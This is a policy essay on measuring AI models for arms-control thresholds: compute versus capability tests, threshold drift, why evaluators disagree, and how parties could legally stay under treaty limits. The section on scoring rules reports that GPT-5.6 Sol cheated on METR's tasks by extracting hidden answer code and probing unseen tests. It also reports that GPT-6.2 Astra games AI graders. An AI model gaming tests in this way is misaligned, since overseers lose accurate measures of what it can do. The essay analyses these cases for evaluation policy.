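They would also have to define a family by something other than its name, since a company can sell unrelated models under one name or the same model under two. A better test is descent, meaning that a model belongs to Heron's family if its training started from Heron's weights. The developer's training records could show this if inspectors were allowed to see them. But a company can also train a new model on Heron's answers, a method called distillation. The new model may acquire many of Heron's skills without containing any of its weights, so a rule based on descent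 alone would miss it.

The warhead rule also assumes that one government controls all the missiles of a type. If B's company published Heron's weights, someone in a third country could fine-tune a version that scores 80. Applying that score to the whole family would put B in breach for something it did not do, but ignoring it would leave a dangerous model that anyone could now reproduce outside the agreement. The parties could avoid part of this problem by testing, before a developer publishes a model's weights, how far fine-tuning can raise its score.

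A register of AI models, like the CFE Treaty's list of vehicle types, would at least record which decisions the parties had already made. But the treaty's Joint Consultative Group was required to meet only twice a year and needed every party's consent to make a decision. Developers can produce new versions of a model every week, so an AI register would need a default score for each new version while the parties discussed it.

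## What would an AI agreement measure?

After deciding which versions count as one model, the parties to an AI agreement would still have to choose what to measure. Researchers and legislators have suggested the compute used to train a model, its scores on capability evaluations, incidents of harm caused by AI, and the judgement of experts who consider all the evidence. These measures differ most in when they become available. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, but can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists.

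| Measure | When the parties know it | Who can check it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before and during training | Inspectors with access to chips and training records | Developers need less compute for the same ability |
| Evaluation score | During training or afterwards | Testers with access to the model | New tools make old models more capable, and test questions leak |
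| Incidents | After harm or a near miss | Victims, investigators and the developer | New kinds of harm fall outside the definition |
| Expert judgement | Once there is enough evidence to assess | Other experts who see the same evidence | Experts can revise it, but their standards may shift |

### Compute thresholds in laws and proposals

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a threshold set too high could be disastrous. The ban would cover models well below the largest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

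Legislators have set higher thresholds with milder consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then do more to assess and reduce risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It mainly requires developers of such models to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

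Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several that would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The outright bans listed in *How to Catch a GPU* start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest of these thresholds is a million times the lowest. They differ partly because they trigger different rules, and a government might accept a reporting duty at a level where it would never accept a ban. They also differ because little is known about how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

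Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, in which crossing the compute threshold leads to scrutiny instead of a ban. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit the model, the developer's security and its management, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

A numerical threshold can still lead to classification disputes, because researchers disagree about which operations to count. Some would count only the main training run, while others would add later training or the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Suppose the company in country B spent 8 × 10²³ FLOP on Heron's main training run and 4 × 10²³ on further training. Under a ban at 10²⁴, Heron is legal if only the main run counts, but including the further training brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁴ and makes it illegal. The European and Californian laws avoid some of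 these disputes by adding the stages of training together.

### Arguments over compute as a proxy

Supporters of compute thresholds stress that compute is physical. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide in large numbers. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", where "excludable" means that governments can stop someone from getting it.

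Compute thresholds also apply before a model is trained. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement has to stop a dangerous model at that stage. Once the model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs a copy as well as everyone who might train another, which would take much more intrusive inspections.

The main objection is that compute is a loose proxy for danger. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but there are exceptions. If B's company had trained Heron with 8 × 10²³ FLOP in total, Heron would be legal under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP despite scoring 57 on the hacking test. A weather-forecasting model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, though it could not hack into computers. Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars, but the parties would then have to agree on what counts as specialised.

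Some researchers would add other measurements, such as the amount and quality of the training data. Scholefield and colleagues cite the objection that nobody has a standard way to measure either. A model's weights are easier to count, but their number largely tracks compute and is harder to monitor.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP and the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years a developer needs an eighth as much, so a training run at the threshold produces a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began, twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. To keep the permitted ability constant, the parties would have to cut the threshold to 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

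The real rate may be faster. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and others, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years into the agreement would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, and the parties would have to cut the threshold to about 3.7 × 10²² to compensate. After a little over four years, a developer could match the best model the agreement originally allowed with a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval.

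The estimate is uncertain, partly because Ho and others' data end in 2023. Progress is also uneven. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A similar invention could make a threshold obsolete between reviews.

Scher and colleagues propose slowing the drift by restricting research into better algorithms. They admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Such restrictions would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because researchers can come up with ideas without using a data centre.

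The alternative is to keep lowering the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal in which the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and another in which it would be revised as often as every couple of months. Frequent revision would be difficult if every party had to consent, as they must in the Joint Consultative Group for conventional forces. A government whose companies were about to benefit from the old threshold would have a reason to delay.

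### When a threshold becomes too low to enforce

A lower threshold is also harder to enforce, because small violations are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a method of enforcement stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

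They measure facilities in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A data centre with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its fairly small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

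Even a modest facility can do a lot of training given enough time. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days, 1,000 would take about 23 days, and 100 would take less than eight months. A country could therefore break the ban that Scher and colleagues propose in a building that satellites would probably miss.

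Their draft bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. To find chips kept elsewhere, it would use sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as well as satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure of 10,000 chips comes from one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a facility is harder to find when a government deliberately hides it, and they think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

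Because of drift, a fixed threshold permits more dangerous models each year, but if the parties keep lowering it, they eventually reach a level they cannot enforce because violations are too hard to detect.

### Arguments for capability thresholds

A capability threshold does not drift in this way. If both countries worry about a model that can break into banks, Heron's score of 57 on a good hacking test matters equally whether training it took 10²⁵ FLOP or 10²³. The agreement would also not cover the weather model.

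AI companies' safety frameworks usually describe their capability thresholds in words. In the October 2024 version of its framework, the American company Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of mass destruction. This wording describes the danger much more directly than a count of operations does. But people must decide what "significantly" means, and companies' decisions under such wording have already led to public disputes.

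Governments could replace the words with a test score, but they would have to agree on what the score proves. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti suggests designing tests around evidence that would persuade a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether novices get further with the model's help than without it. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and developers might release several new models before it ended.

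Others would require developers to show that a model is safe before continuing. Current tests cannot easily support that requirement either. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, has warned that evaluations cannot yet establish with confidence that a system is safe.

A capability threshold would not remove the need to watch data centres either. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors face much the same task under any rule, because they must first establish which models, data and code a developer used. Country A could test Heron perfectly and still not know whether B had a stronger, undeclared model. Inspectors enforcing a capability threshold would have to do much of the work of finding and counting computation that a compute threshold requires, and then run a test whose meaning the parties may dispute.

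Timing is the other weakness. Evaluators can test unfinished versions of a model and stop training if the scores get too high, but by then the weights exist and someone could steal them. A model can also become more capable after it passes a test, for example when someone writes better software for it to use, so a single test before release would not be enough.

### Incidents and expert judgement

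Incidents show what AI systems do outside a laboratory, so a government cannot dismiss them as the result of an artificial test, but they are hard to use as a threshold. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, while investigators were still looking into the cause. To classify a model on the basis of such an attack, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used and whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

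The number of incidents also depends on how many people use a model and how carefully its developer looks for them. A country that reported every incident might look more dangerous than one that hid its incidents. Incidents are therefore better suited to triggering an investigation than a ban. For the worst harms, any response after an incident would come too late.

Experts can consider all of this evidence, including signs that nobody thought of when drafting the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal that replaces numbers with levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. Experts could restrict Heron even if it scored 46, for instance because it had helped in several real break-ins. But a government that disliked the result could say the experts had applied a standard nobody had agreed to. The panel on Iraq's missiles avoided this problem because the Security Council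 had fixed the range limit in advance.

The most workable proposals use compute to decide which models to examine and other evidence to decide what to do about them. The conditional treaty takes this approach, and the European law partly does. This approach reduces the harm from a poor proxy, because a harmless model that crosses the compute threshold faces an audit instead of a ban. It does not solve drift, because a dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold would not be audited. The parties would also need a way to select models below the threshold for scrutiny, as the European Commission can.

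### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but none of their published commitments contains a compute or capability threshold. Their officials first met to discuss them in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed after the change of American president, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

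In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who expected the two sides to begin with basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model". An agreed definition would have been a first step towards a threshold.

The published results of the September summit include no such definition. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about "AI incidents". The White House called these a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said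 that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference does little harm in a press statement, but in a treaty one party could argue that an ordinary chatbot is not a superintelligence and falls outside the rules.

The channel does depend on a kind of threshold, because each government must decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Berkowitz found it unclear what would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. If one country stayed silent about an incident that the other thought serious, neither could cite a rule on whether it should have been reported.

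Ahead of the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods would make a capability threshold easier to negotiate later, since governments that test differently cannot compare scores. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

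After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would apply equally to weak and powerful models.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain will seek international agreement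 before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

None of the four aims includes a number or a test. Burnham also warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, but did not say how to measure how close AI is to it. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may be more specific. Without them, governments could all agree that humans must keep control of AI and still disagree about whether a company whose models do most of its research has broken that principle.

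## Why can two competent evaluators disagree about the same AI model?

A capability threshold is easier to enforce if different evaluators get similar scores for the same model, but often they don't. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent on a set of puzzle games with one test setup and 70.3 percent with another. Such gaps can arise without cheating or mistakes, because evaluators make many choices before they reach a verdict, and competent teams choose differently.

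### The tasks

Two tests of the same skill can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol on its own capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model scored 96.7 percent. Irregular, an outside security company, gave it 197 much harder challenges, and it solved 19, just under 10 percent. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.6* that Irregular judged the model about as good at hacking as its predecessor, or slightly better. If a treaty set its limit at 50 percent on "a test of hacking", the model would be far above the limit on OpenAI's test and far below it on Irregular's.

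Test designers may also choose questions by how models do on them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had got it wrong, so a score doesn't show how often a model fails at easy questions in general.

Evaluators can also reach different scores because their tests mix subjects in different proportions. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, consistently solved 97.5 percent of the groups of questions about maths and symbols, but only 69.9 percent of the groups about images. It would score 92 percent on a test that was four-fifths maths and one-fifth images, but 75 percent if those proportions were reversed.

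### The test setup

The puzzle games that GPT-6.2 Astra played come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the organisation ARC Prize. The model gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose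 from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

OpenAI concluded that tests rarely measure a model separately from the settings it runs with. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. But the same setup can still suit one company's models better than another's.

ARC Prize now reports results from both a standard setup and one adapted to each company's models. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that the standard setup shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

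| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking depends on the setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one. Gemini 4 Argon trails Fable by more than 30 points on the standard setup and is almost level with it on the adapted one.

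Fable's 97.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without labelling the setup. It must come from an adapted setup, because Faisal gives Fable's standard score as 81.2 percent. The same column shows 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September, which looks like a thirteenfold improvement in two months, but the score on the standard setup rose about eightfold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for emphasising the higher figure when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

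For a treaty about dangerous capabilities, the adapted score is closer to what the parties care about, since a criminal would turn on every setting that helped. But a standard setup would be easier to specify in advance, and each party could check that the other had used it.

### Elicitation

OpenAI's staff recognised the missing settings partly because they knew how the company had trained its model. An equally skilled outside evaluator might have accepted the 7.8 percent result. Developers therefore often have an advantage in getting a model to perform well, as do evaluators with more time and money.

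An evaluator has to choose how much the model reasons before it acts. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at the highest level of reasoning, 17.5 percent at a low level, and 35.2 percent with no reasoning at all. An evaluator who tried only the two lowest levels would have concluded that reasoning made the model worse. On the adapted setup, the model scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at any level of reasoning. Each of these twelve runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, so a small institute could not afford to try every combination.

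Evaluators also cannot assume that a setting will affect every model in the same way. Kelly and colleagues found that a high level of reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for consistent answers from 35.3 to 67.6 percent, but barely changed Gemini 4 Neon's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) deals with this by showing a curve of scores at different levels instead of a single number. The curve is more informative, but a treaty would still have to specify which point on it counts.

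A low score shows little about a model's maximum ability, just as a short test flight shows little about a cruise missile's maximum range. So if A and B each tested Heron honestly, A's score of 57 would usually be better evidence of Heron's ability than B's 46, unless the higher score came from luck or from passes that shouldn't have counted.

### The number of attempts

AI models often give different answers to the same question, so a score depends on how many tries the model gets and how the evaluator combines them. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

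1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance on every task and gets four attempts at each. It would pass about 76 percent of the tasks if one success were enough, but fewer than 1 percent if it had to succeed all four times.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed a milder version of this gap on Irregular's long attack exercises. It solved 7 of the 11, or 64 percent, but its average success rate was 28 percent.

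Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure consistency. They arranged the questions in 136 groups of four close variants, ran each model on every question six times, and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2 percent of the time on a single try, but would get all 16 answers right in only 63.0 percent of the groups and at least one right in 99.3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on getting all 16 right, because small error rates add up over 16 answers.

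The right measure depends on how people would use the model. A hacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs the model to succeed only once, but if the first failure would set off an alarm, the model has to succeed on the first try. A company that wants to automate its accounts needs the model to be right nearly every time.

### The scoring rule

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them more than 100 programming tasks and estimates a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

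The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each rule can be defended. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can write the program, which is why METR normally counts cheating as failure. But that rule may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out avoids assuming either that the model could have solved the tasks or that it couldn't, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. On a test of hacking, breaking into the test software might even be evidence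 of the skill being tested.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A treaty with a 24-hour limit would permit GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule and restrict it under either of the others. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thought the wording of the tasks and prompts could affect how often a model cheats, so another careful evaluator might have seen less cheating.

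A scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, tends to reward long answers because they are more likely to include something the graders are looking for. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment lowered the older GPT-5.1's score from 64.2 to 50.9 and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 55.6 to 57.0, putting it ahead.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model's refusals to answer. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, because a model has no good reason to refuse their harmless questions. This rule lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strict measure from 67.4 to 63.0 percent. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the same rule could make a capable model look ignorant. Mowshowitz points out that on one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.5 and a smaller model called GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded the level set for experts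 only after a correction for refusals. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably to avoid this problem.

Some tasks are also easier to grade than others. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to grade questions with short, definite answers. When a different model checked the answers marked wrong, it found that only 3 percent might have been right. For more open-ended work, the grader can matter a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if it isn't what the user wanted.

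### The human baseline

Some thresholds compare a model with people, for example by restricting any model that outperforms an expert. The result then depends on which people took the test and how the evaluators combined their scores.

ARC Prize describes all three versions of its benchmark as fully solvable by humans, but that doesn't mean one person can solve every task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private test and together solved every task. In the second version, between two and ten people attempted each task, and at least two solved it. For the third version, ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with the adapted setup is about 10 points below that estimated average but more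 than 60 points below a perfect score.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by people who completed it. On hard levels, this excludes players who got stuck. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, so it probably compares even better with ordinary players, including those who gave up.

The people tested by Kelly and colleagues got 80.3 percent of the original questions right. The researchers then removed any question that fewer than three of four people had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. The same people scored 90.8 percent on the remaining questions. Removing the hard questions made sense for a test of easy questions, but it also raised the human baseline by more than ten points.

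### From a score to a real-world danger

Even if two evaluators agree on every score, they may disagree about what the scores mean. In OpenAI's safety framework, the top level of hacking ability is "Critical", above "High". A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7 percent on the practice exercises. OpenAI still rated it High rather than Critical, because the model could find flaws and write parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

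High scores on separate steps don't show that a model can complete the whole attack. If an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time, it will complete all ten only about 35 percent of the time. It might do better if it could notice and fix its mistakes, or worse if a single failure alerted the defenders. A human hacker could also take over at the steps where the model fails. Evaluators who make different assumptions about the attacker can therefore draw different conclusions from the same results.

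Real work also tends to be messier than METR's tasks, which have clear goals that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and have less definite measures of success. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of its three time horizons. That was a reasonable judgement, but another expert could have given the 270 hours more weight.

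### How much of the difference is chance?

Suppose an evaluator draws 40 tasks at random from a large collection and a model passes 22 of them, or 55 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for its pass rate on the whole collection runs from roughly 40 to 69 percent. (If evaluators repeated the procedure many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.) The model's true pass rate could therefore be well below or well above a 50 percent threshold.

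More tasks make the interval narrower. To get a margin of plus or minus *w* around a pass rate of *p*, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *w*²

tasks. With *p* at 0.55 and *w* at 0.05, that comes to about 380. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many, about 1,520. Tests of long and difficult tasks are seldom that large, because each task takes experts a long time to write and check. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

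The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. If a test includes several versions of one puzzle, a model that fails one version is more likely to fail the others, so each extra version adds less information. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the correlation within each group of four questions was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the leading models. At 0.20, the 544 questions provide only as much information as about 340 independent ones. The researchers allow for this by treating each group as a unit when they calculate their intervals.

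On the test of 100 break-ins, A's score of 57 has a 95% confidence interval of about 47 to 66, and B's score of 46 has an interval of about 37 to 56. Both intervals include the limit of 50. If Heron had a 50% chance of succeeding at each break-in, two teams using identical methods would get scores at least 11 points apart about one time in seven. Part of the disagreement between A and B may therefore be due to chance.

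A larger test would reduce the part of the disagreement due to luck, but not the part due to the setup. Suppose Heron's true pass rate on such tasks is 57 percent with A's extra software and 46 percent without it. If both teams ran about 9,500 tasks, A would report 56 to 58 percent and B would report 45 to 47. Each team would be more confident in its own figure, but they would still be about 11 points apart. American seismologists had the same problem with Soviet nuclear tests, because averaging more recordings could not correct a formula calibrated for the wrong rock. Similarly, METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only the uncertainty left after METR decided to count cheating as failure. The estimate of 270 hours, which uses a different rule, lies far outside that interval.

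To find the cause of such a gap, evaluators can change one choice at a time, as ARC Prize did when it ran GPT-6 Astra with both setups. A could test Heron again without the extra software, keeping the same tasks and scoring rule. If the score fell from 57 to about 46, and a repeat test gave the same result, the software would explain most of the gap. B could run the reverse test by adding A's software. Mowshowitz would like OpenAI and Anthropic to run their detailed tests on each other's models, which would show whether a high score reflects an unusually capable model or an easy test. If the software explained the gap, A and B would still have to settle what the treaty means by "model".

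## How can a party stay under a threshold without giving up what it limits?

Two honest teams can get different scores for the same AI model, and a party that wants a low score has other ways to get one, many of them legal. Naval architects in the 1920s worked out what a treaty's tonnage limit left uncounted and designed ships to take advantage of it. Engineers at the American chip company Nvidia did the same with export limits a century later. Some navies also reported false figures, which calls for a different response.

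### Warships and the tonnage limits

The Washington Naval Treaty capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and cruisers at 10,000. It measured them by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores on board but no fuel. British designers kept HMS Nelson under the battleship limit by putting all three main gun turrets in front of the bridge, where a shorter belt of heavy armour could protect them.

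The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted aircraft carriers toward its limits only if they were above 10,000 tons, so Japan designed one, the Ryūjō, at about 8,000. Before Japan had finished the ship, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap by counting carriers of any size.

The London treaty also set separate totals for cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches and cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan had used up its allowance for the heavier kind, so it built four Mogami-class cruisers that qualified as the lighter kind, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in turrets that the navy could later replace. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced these with ten 8-inch guns on each ship.

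Japan also lied about the same ships, declaring them at 8,500 tons when its designers had planned for about 9,500. Germany, which had accepted the battleship limit in agreements with Britain, declared the Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but it displaced about 41,000. In 1936 an explosion on board forced the Italian cruiser Gorizia into dry dock at Gibraltar, where the British discovered that it was more than 1,000 tons over its limit.

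A government that objects to a legal design has to get the rule changed, while one that suspects that a ship's reported figure is false has to measure the ship, which the naval treaties gave nobody the right to do.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992.

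Nvidia then produced the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Slower links make it harder to train a model on thousands of chips at once, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built DeepSeek-R1, with 2,048 H800s.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
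|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Under | Under |

In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed criterion and covered every data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, it also set limits based on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. These limits covered chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

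Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance score of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres. Its score and its density of 2.9 were both just under the thresholds. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's performance score but faster memory, which often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. It was therefore poor for training but good for answering users' questions, a use the rule did not measure.

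In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or link speeds, then allowed sales to resume that summer. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy further, agreeing to consider chips case by case if they had a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500. The H200, an H100 with faster memory, met both conditions.

Nvidia published its chips' specifications, so the dispute was not over false figures. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to stay under the threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Each revision of the rules took longer than that, but the United States could make it alone. Parties to a treaty would need each other's consent, including that of any party benefiting from the gap.

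### Moving effort to what an AI threshold leaves out

A limit on training compute does not count the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer could therefore stay under the limit by training a smaller model, then make up for its size by letting it try each task many times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on the main training run but accepts that governments may eventually have to limit training after that run, or use of the model, as well.

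Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, leaves the other model's compute out of the new model's total. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If an agreement counted only the compute used to train the new model, a party could benefit from a foreign company's compute without declaring any of it.

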